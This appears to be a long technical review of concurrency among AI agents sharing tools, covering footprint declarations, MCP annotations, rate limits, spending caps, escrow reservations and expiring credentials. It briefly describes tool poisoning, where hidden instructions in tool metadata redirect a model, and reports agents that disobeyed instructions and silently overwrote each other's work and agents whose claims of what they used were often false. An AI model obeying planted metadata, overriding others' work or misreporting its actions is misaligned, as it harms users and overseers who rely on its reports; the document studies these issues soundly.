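Plain text comparison missed 43% of the conflicts, but the team chose cases where names were likely to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't show how often adapters go wrong in ordinary use. The perfect score for canonical names also calls for some caution, because the same team wrote the naming rules and the test suite, and people tend to write rules for the aliases they have thought of. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the suite as only a partial validation. They leave for future work a fuzzer, a program that would try many unusual inputs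 to find bad scopes.

Canonical names help only if both calls contain some name for the shared object. When two calls each create a ticket, neither refers to the sequence that supplies ticket numbers, so there is no name to convert.

### Why narrow scopes are worse than broad ones

A second Atomix experiment put errors into the adapters' declarations and ran 200 trials with each kind of error. It counted invariant violations, which are breaches of the rules the final state had to satisfy. In the team's related tests, one such violation is an order that ends up both cancelled and modified. Correct declarations and scopes that were too broad produced no violations, while scopes that were too narrow produced 66.

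The difference follows from the conflict test. Let R and W be the true read and write sets, and R′ and W′ the declared ones. If the declarations include everything that the calls touch, then

W(x) ∩ (R(y) ∪ W(y)) ⊆ W′(x) ∩ (R′(y) ∪ W′(y)),

and the same holds with x and y exchanged. Any real overlap is therefore also an overlap between the declarations. Extra entries can only add conflicts, so calls that pass the test with broad declarations would pass it with exact ones too. But if either author omits the shared object, the overlap disappears from the right-hand side and the test lets the pair through. Engineers say that a broad scope "fails closed", because the mistake blocks something harmless, and that a narrow scope "fails open".

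If two tools use the same object and either tool's declared footprint omits it, a test for overlap between the footprints will miss that object. As a rough illustration, suppose each tool's developer forgets to list the object one time in ten, independently of the other. Both footprints will include it in only 81% of pairs, so the test will miss it in the other 19%.

Failing to declare reads can do nearly as much damage as having no protection at all. In another test by Mohammadi and colleagues, four agents worked on the same shop orders, some trying to cancel them and others to change their addresses. The full Atomix system allowed no invariant violations. When the team switched off only the registration of reads, so that all writes were still declared, violations rose to 4.83 per run, compared with 4.97 when the agents ran without transactions. The team forced the agents to overlap, so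 these rates are far higher than ordinary work would produce.

Broad scopes make agents wait. When Mohammadi and colleagues had agents work on separate orders but share one global lock, each task waited an average of 564 milliseconds with 16 agents and 2,369 milliseconds with 64. With a separate scope for each order, there was no wait. Broad scopes can also make agents repeat work. Lyu and colleagues tried a classical method that lets agents run freely and restarts one whenever a conflict turns up. Because agents read so widely, this method restarted an agent about once per trial, used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn, and was slightly slower. The reads in that experiment were real, but reads that existed only in an over-broad declaration would have triggered the same restarts.

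In a reordering test, a broad scope removes some legitimate swaps and leaves part of the monitor's behaviour untested. A narrow scope is more serious because it adds swaps between histories that really differ.

### Rebuilding reads from traffic

If authors forget things, a server might do better by recording what agents actually request. Khan (2026) describes S-Bus, a server that does this for agents sharing named pieces of text, which he calls shards. Whenever an agent fetches a shard over HTTP, S-Bus logs the shard's name and version. When the agent tries to save its work, S-Bus rejects the save if any other shard in the agent's log has changed since the agent fetched it. The agent then has to read again.

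In Khan's example, two agents read a database description that specifies PostgreSQL, and a third agent then changes it to SQLite. The first two try to save a migration script and a set of tests written for PostgreSQL. S-Bus rejects both saves, although neither agent declared what it had read.

Lyu and colleagues remark that S-Bus could not observe 74% of the reads on its main workload. Khan reports this figure as 95,022 of 128,622 reads, or 73.9%, across ten sets of programming tasks with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The share ranged from 51% to 84% between sets. But Khan defines a hidden read more narrowly than the remark suggests, as a mention of a shard's name in the agent's output without a matching fetch. The agent may be working from a copy of the shard that is still in its context, rather than contacting an unknown outside resource.

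Khan is inconsistent about which fetches count. His description of the method classifies a mention as hidden if the agent has not fetched the shard earlier in the session, but his discussion of the result classifies it as hidden unless the agent fetched the shard in the same step. In his example, an agent fetches a shard at step 5 and relies on it from memory at step 12, and the second use counts as hidden. The per-step rule fits the rest of his evidence better. On the same workload, the log for the whole session contained 99.8% of the shard uses that the agents reported, which would be surprising if three-quarters of the mentions had concerned shards the agents had never fetched.

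The 99.8% relies on agents' reports of what they used, which are unreliable. In a sample of 400 pairs of a step and a shard, a language model judged that 32% of the claimed uses were not genuine, and a human annotator put the share at 49%. Khan therefore claims less than 70% coverage of genuine reads. Searching the agents' recent output for shard names is no better as a measure of use. In a separate test, it found only 7% of the uses that the agents reported, and an agent can also mention a shard without depending on its contents. The 74% is best read as a warning about matching each step only to its own requests, not as an estimate of how much of a typical footprint goes undeclared.

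Logging works well for the reads it covers. Khan had four agents plan a data pipeline together, each writing one component and reading all four. With the check on logged reads switched off, 590 of 639 saves were based on an outdated version of another agent's component, compared with none of 638 when it was on. The rate without the check was high in large part because the set-up had every agent keep changing something the others needed.

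Even a complete log of requests has gaps. An S-Bus server records only its own traffic, so if a company runs two of them, Khan notes, reads that cross from one to the other appear in neither log. S-Bus also doesn't detect phantoms, which are objects that appear after an agent has searched for everything of that kind. The search result is then out of date, but none of the version numbers the agent recorded have changed. A log of requests also omits anything a service reads between receiving a request and replying. For example, a log of requests to the ticket tracker would contain the project's name and the reply "done", but wouldn't mention the number sequence.

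*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea to programmers' files. Its system, STORM, keeps a version counter for every file and rejects an agent's edit if any file the agent has read has since changed. This check can be too broad, because a change to an irrelevant line in one of those files also blocks the edit. It can also be too narrow, because STORM records only what agents do through its own file editor and keeps counters only for files. If two agents' programs used the same test database, no counter would cover it.

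STORM's managing agent also assigns each programming agent a set of files at the start, in effect declaring a footprint for the whole task. Liu and colleagues report that this reduces conflicts but doesn't eliminate them, because agents still read and edit shared modules outside their sets. In a comparison system that used only instructions to keep agents apart, the agents often disobeyed and silently overwrote one another's work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that system passed an average of 65.4% of each repository's tests, compared with 82.5% for STORM. STORM's agents also left comments explaining their intentions, so version tracking may not account for the whole gain.

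### Flags in place of footprints

Most tools come with much less information than an Atomix scope. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which servers offer tools to agents, lets a server attach short annotations to each tool. Its specification of November 2025 defines four about behaviour:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may destroy or overwrite things, not only add them.
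- `idempotentHint`: repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does.

The defaults are cautious. If a server omits the annotations, a client should assume that the tool may write, make destructive changes, have a further effect when repeated, and reach the outside world.

None of these annotations names a resource. If a tool's read-only flag is truthful, its write set is empty, but its read set is still unknown. A developer can therefore run two read-only tools at the same time. A careful developer has to run a read-only tool and a writing tool in sequence, because the flags do not show whether the writing tool changes what the other reads. The idempotence hint provides slightly more information, since a call that is not idempotent must read something before it writes, as `create_ticket` does,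 but the hint does not identify what the call reads.

"Does not modify its environment" is also open to interpretation. A search tool may use up part of an allowance or add a line to an access log, and its author may still reasonably call it read-only because it changes none of the documents. The flag is then wrong for the purposes of the conflict test, which has to account for those other changes too.

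The specification warns that all annotations are hints, and tells clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper on software for controlling what agents may do, describes attacks that justify this caution. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or other metadata, which can change the behaviour of a model that reads them. The paper calls for checks on a tool's origin and metadata, and for a review of its capabilities that is visible to the user.

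Those precautions deal with dishonest servers. A trusted server's annotation may still be wrong because its author overlooked a side effect or because the service changed later.

### What to assume when a declaration is missing

A developer has to decide how to treat a tool with no flag. They can run tools in parallel unless somebody has marked them as unsafe, or run them in sequence unless somebody has marked them as safe.

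Speed is a serious argument for the parallel policy. In one of Khan's experiments, 16 agents finished in 5.5 seconds when run in parallel and 99 seconds when run in sequence. Developers facing that delay may also be tempted to mark tools as safe without checking. Supporters can also argue that a missing flag will cause a visible failure, and the developer will then add the flag.

This works for conflicts that produce an error message, such as when two tools try to open the same file and the operating system refuses the second. But no message appeared when the two new tickets exchanged numbers, or when the Kubernetes agents left a faulty copy on the cluster. When Khan switched off his check, all 590 outdated saves went through as normal, and he could count them only because he had built a counter into the server. Mohammadi and colleagues found their 66 violations by testing for them. Without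 such a counter or test, a developer would have had no reason to add a flag.

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, apply the opposite reasoning to a related choice. Their research assistant, Munin, screens papers to decide which to read in full. If it keeps an irrelevant paper, the record of the run shows one unnecessary reading. If it rejects a relevant one, the result looks the same to the user as if the collection had never contained the answer. Fischer and colleagues therefore adjusted the screening to keep doubtful papers. By the same logic, a tool without a flag should run in sequence, because running it in sequence unnecessarily causes a measurable delay, while wrongly running it in parallel may leave no sign.

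Munin's limit on tool calls could also cause a silent failure, even between read-only tools. The assistant can make at most 30 calls per answer and must then write up what it has. Suppose it has made 29 calls and requests two searches, and the software runs whichever arrives first. The answer will draw on only that search, with no error message. Both searches may be correctly flagged as read-only, and neither tool's author would have had reason to list a call counter that belongs to the assistant.

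The choice of default has a limited effect because a default applies only when the declaration is missing. `create_ticket` had a declaration, so even a developer following the cautious policy would have run the two creation calls together. Fischer and colleagues describe a similar problem with missing authors in bibliographic records. A language model tends to read an empty field as "not applicable", so Munin inserts an explicit marker for "unknown". Footprints rarely make that distinction, so a tool's author will produce the same list whether they have checked that the tool writes nothing else or have never considered the question.

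### Which omissions researchers have counted

The measured errors all concern objects that somebody had already named. Mohammadi and colleagues tested paths, records and page elements, Khan tested pieces of text on his own server, and Liu and colleagues tracked files. To score a missed conflict, the experimenters had to know beforehand which object the two calls shared. This makes it hard to extend their results to quotas or clocks, whose omission none of them counted. A quota often belongs to an account and not to any object in the request, and a tool may read the clock without taking a time as an argument. The 12 missed conflicts in 28 came from failures to match names that were present in the calls. Better matching can't help where no name is present, and nobody has measured how often tool authors overlook such state.

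## Rate limits, quotas and spending caps

A rate limit restricts how fast a customer can send requests to a service, a quota how much they can use in a given period, and a spending cap how much they can spend. Each relies on a counter that changes with every accepted call and determines whether later calls succeed. The counter usually belongs to an account or organisation, so a declared footprint can easily omit it.

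### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, a counter with a capacity C, a refill rate r and a current level L. The tokens are permits to make calls, but this section calls them "units" because "token" also means a piece of text that a language model processes.

When a call that costs c units arrives, the service first adds the refill for the time t since it last updated the level, up to the capacity:

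L ← min(C, L + r·t)

If the bucket contains at least as many units as a call requires, the service subtracts those units and carries out the call. Otherwise it refuses the call. A bucket that holds up to 60 units and refills at one unit per second allows 60 one-unit calls at once after a minute without calls, and then one call per second.

According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic limits access to its models with token buckets and may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second. Two agents sharing an account can then exceed the limit by sending requests in the same second, even if the account has been idle for an hour.

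GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a different method for the interface programs use to access GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The main allowances cover fixed windows, mostly of an hour, and are restored in full only when the next window begins.

### Who draws on the same limit

Anthropic applies its limits to a whole organisation, so two teams with separate keys can still compete for the same allowance. An organisation can set lower limits for individual workspaces. In Anthropic's example, an organisation may send 40,000 input tokens per minute and restricts one workspace to 30,000. This leaves at least 10,000 for the other workspaces, but reserves nothing for the restricted one, so the others can still use all 40,000.

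Two agents can share a rate limit even when they use different models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one limit. Anthropic also has limit groups for resources such as files, batches of requests and the web search tool.

Most of these limits apply to the requests for model output that an application sends on an agent's behalf, not to tool calls. But the agent can't make its next tool call if the application can't get that output. One agent's long documents may therefore use up a shared limit and stop another agent from creating a ticket.

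GitHub limits tool calls directly. Requests without a login share 60 calls per hour for each internet address. A logged-in user gets 5,000 per hour, shared among the user's personal access tokens and every app that acts for them. Some apps owned by large organisations have a higher limit of 15,000, but their calls also count towards the 5,000 limit on the user's other tools. If such an app makes 10,000 calls in an hour, it still has 5,000 left, while an agent that uses the same person's access token has none.

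GitHub also has secondary limits. Most reads count as one point and most writes as five, and each endpoint (one address in the interface) is limited to 900 points per minute. A user can generally create no more than 80 pieces of content per minute, including those made by hand on the website, so a person working in a browser can use up an agent's allowance. GitHub may change the secondary limits without notice or apply them for undisclosed reasons, and it offers no way to check how close a user is to them. Even a careful tool author therefore could not write a complete footprint for such a service.

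The conflict test treats two read-only calls as safe together, but reads also use up quota units. If the footprints are complete, each call reads and writes the quota counter, so any two calls on the same account conflict. That result would be correct but nearly useless, because every call would have to run in sequence. It is more useful to know at which counter levels the order of the calls matters.

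### When order decides who succeeds

Take two calls with costs a and b, and a bucket at level L. Suppose that nothing refills between the calls and that a refused call costs nothing. Let b be the larger cost, or equal to a. There are four cases:

- If L < a, the service refuses both calls in either order.
- If a ≤ L < b, only the cheaper call succeeds. If it goes first, it leaves even less for the other. If it goes second, the refusal of the other has cost nothing.
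- If b ≤ L < a + b, either call would succeed alone but the two don't fit together. The first succeeds and the second fails.
- If L ≥ a + b, both succeed.

Order therefore changes who succeeds exactly when

max(a, b) ≤ L < a + b.

In the running example, suppose the company sends both agents' calls through one integration account. Agent A's message uses 6 units and agent B's ticket uses 7.

| Starting level | Message first | Ticket first | Does order matter? |
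|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | message succeeds, ticket fails, 0 left | ticket fails, message succeeds, 0 left | no |
| 10 | message succeeds, ticket fails, 4 left | ticket succeeds, message fails, 3 left | yes |
| 13 | both succeed, 0 left | both succeed, 0 left | no |

The calls are conditionally independent, and the condition concerns a number that neither call's declared footprint mentions.

If two calls use 6 and 7 whole units of a shared quota, their order matters when 7 to 12 units remain, because there is enough for either call but not both. For calls that use a and b units, the number of such levels is always (a + b) − max(a, b) = min(a, b), the size of the smaller call. Two one-unit calls therefore conflict only when exactly one unit remains. Heavy use makes conflicts more likely because it keeps the remaining quota low.

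Checking pairs of calls at the starting level isn't enough when more calls follow. Suppose three calls use 4 units each and the level is 10. Any two of them fit, so every pair commutes at that level. But after one has run, the level is 6, and the other two no longer both fit. In a log of all three, a monitor's developer could safely swap the first and second calls, but swapping the second and third would change which call fails.

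### Refill, counted refusals and retries

Refill changes the levels at which order matters. Suppose the bucket gains 3 units between the message and the ticket, whichever comes first. At a level of 10, both calls now succeed in either order. At a level of 5, whichever call goes first fails, but the refill then brings the level to 8 and the second call succeeds, so it is now better to go second. Order now matters at levels 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9.

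The number of units a request uses may also depend on what ran earlier. Anthropic usually doesn't count text read from a cache toward its input limits, so a request may use few units if an earlier one stored the same opening text, and many otherwise.

An earlier call can even increase what a later one may do. Anthropic's "ramp limits" restrict how fast an organisation's use of a model can grow by capping each minute's use at the recent per-minute peak plus a fixed step. Suppose the recent peak is 100 units per minute and the step is 20, so the ceiling is 120. One agent's job needs 115 units in a minute, and another's needs 130. If the smaller job runs in the minute before the larger, the ceiling rises to 135 and both finish. If the larger job runs first, it reaches the ceiling and some of its requests fail.

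If a service counts refused calls against the limit, the order of calls matters at more levels. In the example with a level of 6, suppose a refusal uses one unit. If the message goes first, it succeeds. If the ticket goes first, its refusal reduces the level to 5, and the message fails too. On GitHub, an app that keeps sending requests while over its limit may lose access altogether, so one agent's persistent retries could shut out every other agent that uses the app.

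Most refusals from a refilling bucket are temporary, so a client program can try again. Anthropic's responses often include a `retry-after` value, the number of seconds to wait. When there is no such value, clients commonly use exponential backoff, making each wait about twice as long as the last. GitHub recommends this for secondary limits if requests still fail after a first wait of at least a minute.

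If both agents retry until they succeed, the message and the ticket will both exist. The order can still matter to anything that depends on when a call succeeded, and retrying can change that order. Agent A may try to send its message first, get a refusal and wait 30 seconds, while agent B creates its ticket at once. The message would then come first in a log sorted by first attempt but second in one sorted by success.

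Both services also report the remaining allowance in their response headers. Strictly speaking, almost any two calls on one account therefore fail to commute, because the second caller receives a lower number. This can matter if the application passes the number to the agent, which may then plan around it, but is harmless if the application discards the headers. Anthropic rounds the number of remaining tokens to the nearest thousand, which hides small differences, but it does not round the number of remaining requests.

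### Agents that shared one key

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (*HIVEMIND*, 2026) ran 11 Claude Code agents at once on 15 April 2026, using one API key and one network proxy. Three agents failed partway through their work, after using about 45,000 tokens each. The team argues that the API had enough capacity for all 11 and that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

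This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from one incident. The errors were two broken connections and one failure code from an intermediate server, not the code that Anthropic returns when an organisation exceeds a rate limit. The agents may have overloaded the shared network proxy instead of using up their allowance. This makes little difference to the argument about footprints, because the proxy, like the allowance, was a shared object that none of the agents' calls named.

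Agyemang and colleagues then built HIVEMIND, a program that sits between the agents and the model's interface. It limits how many requests are in progress at once, tracks the remaining allowance, slows down when errors or delays increase, gives each agent a token budget, and retries failed requests. They tested it on a simulated interface in seven scenarios. In the scenario with five agents, no agents failed with or without HIVEMIND. In the other six, which had 10 to 50 agents, 72–100% of the agents failed without it and 0–18% failed with it.

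Most of the scheduler's benefit seems to come from retrying failed requests. Agyemang and colleagues switched off parts of the scheduler in turn in a scenario with 11 agents. Seven agents failed without retries, and nine failed when the scheduler only limited simultaneous requests. None failed when only that limit was removed. Real agents without a scheduler would probably do better than the simulated ones, because the simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, whereas Anthropic's client software retries automatically. With the full scheduler, 18% of agents failed in the main test of this scenario and none failed when the team repeated it for this comparison, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

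The team prefers central retries because agents that retry separately may all try again at the same moment and exceed the limit again, a problem called a thundering herd. The concern is reasonable, though adding a random delay to each wait reduces the problem. But the comparison removed retries altogether, so it does not show how much better central retries are than separate ones.

A service can also queue excess requests instead of refusing them. Agyemang and colleagues ran ten agents against each of two local model servers that do this, and no agents failed, with or without HIVEMIND. When a service queues requests, their order affects how long each agent waits but not which agents fail.

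None of these experiments ran the same calls in both orders. They show that agents with separate tasks can make one another fail through a shared interface. The agents that did not fail on 15 April happened to be the ones whose requests were spread out. A monitor that read only a failed agent's log might attribute the failure to that agent, even though the other ten had helped cause it.

### Cooldowns that outlast the shortage

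One agent's use of a quota can affect another even after the quota has recovered. Many organisations send their model requests through a gateway, a server that forwards each request to one of several copies of a model, called deployments. When a deployment returns an error, the gateway may stop using it for a few seconds and keep a cooldown record. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how these records affect tenants, the separate teams or customers that share a gateway.

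In LiteLLM, the most closely tested gateway, all tenants share one cooldown record for each deployment. This makes sense if the deployment has broken down, because the other tenants don't have to discover the fault themselves. But the error that triggered the cooldown may only mean that one tenant's traffic has used up a quota. If the quota recovers before the cooldown ends, the gateway spends the rest of the cooldown withholding a deployment that could serve everyone.

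Gao and colleagues observed this with a 15-second cooldown. Three, six and nine seconds after the first tenant's traffic stopped, the shared quota was available again and requests sent directly to the model succeeded. The gateway still refused the second tenant, even though the two tenants had separate allowances. The gateway would have served the second tenant's request if it had arrived before the first tenant's traffic.

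The effect appears only above a certain load. In one test, two simulated deployments could each accept eight requests in two seconds. The second tenant's route never changed in ten trials when the first tenant sent up to 16 requests, but changed every time when the first tenant sent 20 or more.

When a gateway reroutes a request, the change may go unnoticed because the agent receives no error that would prompt a retry. Many gateways have fallback deployments that still answer the request, possibly using a different model or a data centre in another region.

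To fix this, Gao and colleagues gave each tenant its own cooldown record for rate-limit errors and kept shared records for other faults. They compared the two designs in five paired runs, each with four gateway processes and 12 requests from the second tenant after the quota had recovered. With shared records, 54 of the 60 requests went to a fallback, while none did with separate records.

With separate records, each tenant has to find out for itself that a quota is exhausted. When 64 tenants met rate-limit errors at the same time, the median number of requests that reached the deployments rose from 15 to 209. Gao and colleagues also tried shortening the shared cooldown from 12 seconds to one. This restored service to the second tenant, but it also let the first resume at once and doubled requests during an overload from 10 to 20.

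Neither design is right for every quota. If one tenant exhausts its own quota, the others should be able to continue, but if the exhausted quota is shared, all of them should wait. The error code is the same in both cases, so the gateway would need to know who owns each quota. Gao and colleagues used simulated and self-hosted deployments, and their results don't show how often this interference occurs between companies' agents in practice.

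### Spending caps

The order in which agents run does not affect a bill that only adds up their charges. If agent A's work costs $6 and agent B's costs $7, the total is $13 whichever runs first.

Under a spending cap, the remaining budget acts like the level of a bucket. If a service refuses any call that would exceed the cap, the order of calls can again determine which agent succeeds. For example, the last $10 may cover A's work or B's work but not both, so whichever agent goes first prevents the other from finishing.

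Spending caps usually reset only once a month, so waiting a few seconds doesn't help. On Anthropic's three standard tiers, the monthly caps for an organisation are $500, $1,000 and $200,000. Once an organisation reaches its cap, its requests fail until the first of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a similar rule for individual workspaces, whose requests fail until the next billing period or until the customer raises the cap.

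A program can easily mistake this long interruption for a short one. Anthropic returns the same general error type for its own monthly cap as for an ordinary rate limit. A detail code distinguishes them, and the response for the cap never includes a `retry-after` value. If a tool reported both to the agent as "busy, try again", the agent would keep retrying for the rest of the month.

Some spending caps let a call through if any budget remains, add its cost afterwards, and block later calls once the total reaches the cap. Under such a cap, the order of two calls matters whenever the remaining budget is above zero and no greater than the larger cost. Suppose the calls cost 6 and 7. With a remaining budget of 10, both go through in either order, and the total exceeds the cap by 3. With a budget of 7, running the call that costs 6 first leaves one unit, so the other can follow, but running the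 call that costs 7 first leaves nothing, so the other is blocked. To predict whether two calls commute, a developer has to know when the software checks the budget as well as how much is left.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested five common ways of limiting an agent, some by counting steps and others by counting money. In a task that kept retrying, all five let the agent exceed the spending limit in all 30 runs.

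He also tested what happens when several agents check the same budget at once. Three agents shared a cap of 60 units, each unit being a thousandth of a US cent. Each agent estimated that its call would cost at most 31, checked that this amount was available, made the call and then recorded the actual cost of 23. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and spent a total of 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one demonstration.

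The conflict occurred because the three checks overlapped, so reordering whole calls would not reveal it. If the agents had run one after another, in any order, the first two would have spent 46 and the third would have found only 14 left and stopped, so the total could not have reached 69.

Khan found the same pattern in 11 entries of a catalogue he compiled from public reports about 21 software projects. The catalogue contains 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, for many reasons. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Because Khan searched for such failures, the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are.

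### Tiered prices

Even without a spending cap, the order of calls can also affect which agent's calls are charged. Suppose a service gives a company 1,000 free calls per month and charges $0.01 for each further call. If one agent makes 800 calls and another makes 400, the company owes $2 for the 200 extra calls, whatever the order.

The order of the calls determines which agent pays. If the agent with 800 calls goes first, it leaves 200 free calls for the other agent, which pays for its remaining 200. If the agent with 400 calls goes first, it leaves 600 free calls, and the agent with 800 pays for 200. Either way, the second agent pays the full $2. If the agents take turns throughout the month at a steady ratio of two calls to one, they split the charge in about that ratio, $1.33 to $0.67.

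In general, the order of the calls affects how the bill is divided whenever both agents make calls that together exceed the remaining free allowance. The calls still commute if nothing the agents' tools can reach depends on that division, since the order then affects only the bill. But if each agent's department has its own budget, a charge to the second agent may use up its department's budget and block its next call.

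A company can avoid this by dividing the charge at the end of the month in proportion to each agent's calls. The agents in the example would then owe $1.33 and $0.67 regardless of the order of their calls. This works for accounting, but it doesn't help software that has to decide during the month whether an agent may continue.

### Reserving amounts in advance

Database designers faced the same problem with bank balances and warehouse stock, which many transactions change at once. They usually locked a record until a transaction finished, but a transaction waiting for a person or a distant machine can hold its lock for a long time. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil proposed that a transaction reserve only the quantity it needs and leave the rest available.

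The system grants a reservation only if the update will remain possible at any later time, in any order and together with any subset of the updates it has already granted. To check this efficiently, it keeps three numbers for each quantity: the lowest value it could reach, the value it will have if every current transaction succeeds, and the highest value it could reach. O'Neil works through an example that starts with 100 items in stock:

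| Event | Lowest | If all succeed | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sale 1 reserves 50 and requires that at least 0 remain | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sale 2 asks for 50 and requires that at least 20 remain; the system refuses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sale 2 reserves 20 and requires that at least 30 remain | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Sale 1 asks for 20 more; the system refuses | 30 | 30 | 100 |
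| A delivery reserves space for 30 items | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| Sale 1 succeeds | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Sale 2 fails and returns its 20 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| The delivery succeeds | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The system refuses sale 1's second request because granting it could leave only 10 items, and sale 2 had a guarantee of at least 30. The delivery might fail, so it doesn't raise the lowest value until it succeeds. Once the reservations are in place, the sales and the delivery can finish in any order, and the stock ends at 80 as long as the same ones succeed.

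The order of the reservations still matters, but only when the limit lacks room for both. If 10 units remain and two agents ask to reserve 6 and 7, whichever request comes first succeeds and the other fails, as before. But the conflict now occurs in one short step at the start, so the agent whose request fails can stop before doing any work. After that step, agents can use what they have reserved in any order.

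Reservations usually have to exceed the actual cost, because nobody knows beforehand how much text a model will produce. In another version of Khan's test with the cap of 60, each agent had to reserve 31 units before its call. The first reservation left 29, so the other two agents failed and total spending was 23. Exact reservations of 23 units would have let two agents make their calls under the cap. Khan's default cost-estimation method reserved 2.5 times the actual cost at the median and 6.2 times on average.

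When its call finished, the first agent returned the 8 units it hadn't used, as a successful transaction does in O'Neil's method. By then, the other two agents had been refused and had given up. If one of them had waited, it would have found 37 units available and could have run.

Khan also divided the budget equally before the agents started. With a cap of 60, each of the three agents received 20, less than its estimate of 31, so none ran. With a cap of 100, each received a little over 33, and all three completed their calls for a total of 69. No agent's success depended on what the others did, so their order could not matter, but with equal shares, one agent's unused budget doesn't help another that runs short.

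His own software for dividing budgets uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program in which two agents hold the same budget. A correctly written lock in Python kept spending under the cap equally well, but a programmer can forget to add a lock, whereas the Rust compiler checks automatically.

O'Neil only lets programs ask whether a condition holds as part of a reservation request. They cannot read the three numbers as ordinary data. If a program could read the current stock, its result would depend on which sales had already gone through, and the calls would no longer commute. An agent that receives the remaining allowance in every response header has the kind of access O'Neil ruled out.

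Escrow also requires every user of the limit to take part. A company can make its own agents reserve their share of a provider's allowance in a ledger, but the ledger won't include issues that an employee creates on GitHub's website. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum allowed usage, with no guaranteed minimum, so a provider may refuse a call even if the company has reserved enough units for it. The company can set aside a margin for limits it knows about, but it can't calculate one for GitHub's undisclosed limits.

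## Clocks, expiry times and caches

Unlike a quota, which runs down only with use, time passes whether or not anyone makes a call. When a program runs calls one after another, each call delays those behind it, so it in effect writes to the clock, and any call whose outcome depends on the time reads from it. Calls can also affect each other through a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers so that a program needn't fetch them again. Even a call that only reads can change what the cache holds for the next caller.

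### How one call delays another

Suppose calls x and y are both ready at time T and take d(x) and d(y) seconds. If x runs first, y starts at T + d(x). If y runs first, x starts at T + d(y). Both orders finish at T + d(x) + d(y). The order matters only if something happens between a call's two possible starting times that changes what the call does, such as a password expiring or a rate limit refilling.

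As with quotas, adding the clock to every footprint would be accurate but unhelpful, because the conflict test would then reject every pair.

Calls that run in parallel don't wait for each other, so this kind of dependence disappears unless they slow each other down by competing for a resource. If agents take turns, each waits for the other's reasoning as well as its tool calls. *Position*, a conference presentation on concurrency in multi-agent systems, puts tool calls at milliseconds and a model's reasoning at seconds to minutes. The reasoning may therefore cause most of the delay.

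### Timestamps and time windows

If a call has to wait, a service that records the time of the call will record a later time. A few seconds usually don't matter, but they can move a record into a different month. Suppose agent B is ready to create its billing ticket at 23:59:50 on 31 March, but agent A's message to the ops channel goes first and takes 20 seconds because of a large attachment. The tracker will then date the ticket in April instead of March, and a monthly report will count it in April.

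Two runs that make the same calls in the same order still produce different timestamps, so a changed timestamp alone doesn't show an order effect. The change matters only if a later call behaves differently because of it.

Two read-only calls can also depend on each other through the clock. Suppose call A is a search that takes 40 seconds, and call B lists the tickets created in the last hour, one of which is 59 minutes and 50 seconds old. If A runs first, B omits that ticket. Both tools are correctly flagged as read-only, so a developer who followed the usual advice would run them in any order.

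Over longer periods, the same command can have different effects depending on the date. Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software* that agent benchmark environments drift after release as outside dependencies change. Swapping two neighbouring calls will rarely move either one past such a change, but logs from different months could easily come from before and after it.

### A credential that expires

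Suppose B's call needs a credential that expires in 30 seconds, and A's call takes 40 seconds and doesn't use the credential. B's call succeeds if it runs first, but if it has to wait for A's, the credential expires ten seconds before B's call starts and the service rejects it.

Let E be the credential's remaining life and d(A) the length of A's call, and suppose the service checks the credential when a call starts. Order then matters exactly when

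0 < E ≤ d(A).

If both calls need the credential, A's may fail too. In this table, A still takes 40 seconds and B takes 5:

| Remaining life | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | A succeeds, B fails | B succeeds, A fails |
| 30 seconds | A succeeds, B fails | both succeed |
| 50 seconds | both succeed | both succeed |

The order of the calls now matters for any remaining life up to 40 seconds, the length of the longer call. With a quota, order mattered only over a range of levels as wide as the smaller call. One slow call can therefore make order matter over a long period, even if every other call is quick.

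An application can avoid these failures by renewing credentials early. But if the service cancels the old credential when it issues a new one, one agent's renewal can lock out another agent that still holds the old one. The current credential is then another shared object that the tools' footprints may not list.

### Timeouts and deadlines

A timeout limits a single call, and a deadline limits a whole task. An example in UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the evaluation software Inspect, gives an agent 15 minutes for the task and 3 minutes for any one command, so that a stuck command can't use up all the time. When a task reaches its limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect.

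A deadline is like a quota of time, except that a call interrupted by a deadline has used up all the remaining time, while a call refused under a quota may use none of it. Suppose one command needs 2 minutes, another needs 10, and 8 minutes remain. If the short command runs first, it finishes and the deadline interrupts the long one, but if the long command runs first, neither finishes. Order matters whenever there is enough time for the shorter command but not for both, here from 2 minutes up to just under 12.

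A 3-minute timeout on each command would remove the dependence in this case. The long command would fail after 3 minutes whichever command ran first, leaving enough time for the short one.

A timeout can also lead an agent to repeat an action that the service has already carried out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a timeout after dispatch, in which the agent gets only an error even though the server received the request and may have carried it out. Suppose A's traffic slows the ticket tracker so much that it creates B's ticket but replies after B's `create_ticket` call has timed out. B may try again and create a second ticket. If B had made its call before A's traffic began, the reply would have arrived in time and B would have created only one ticket.

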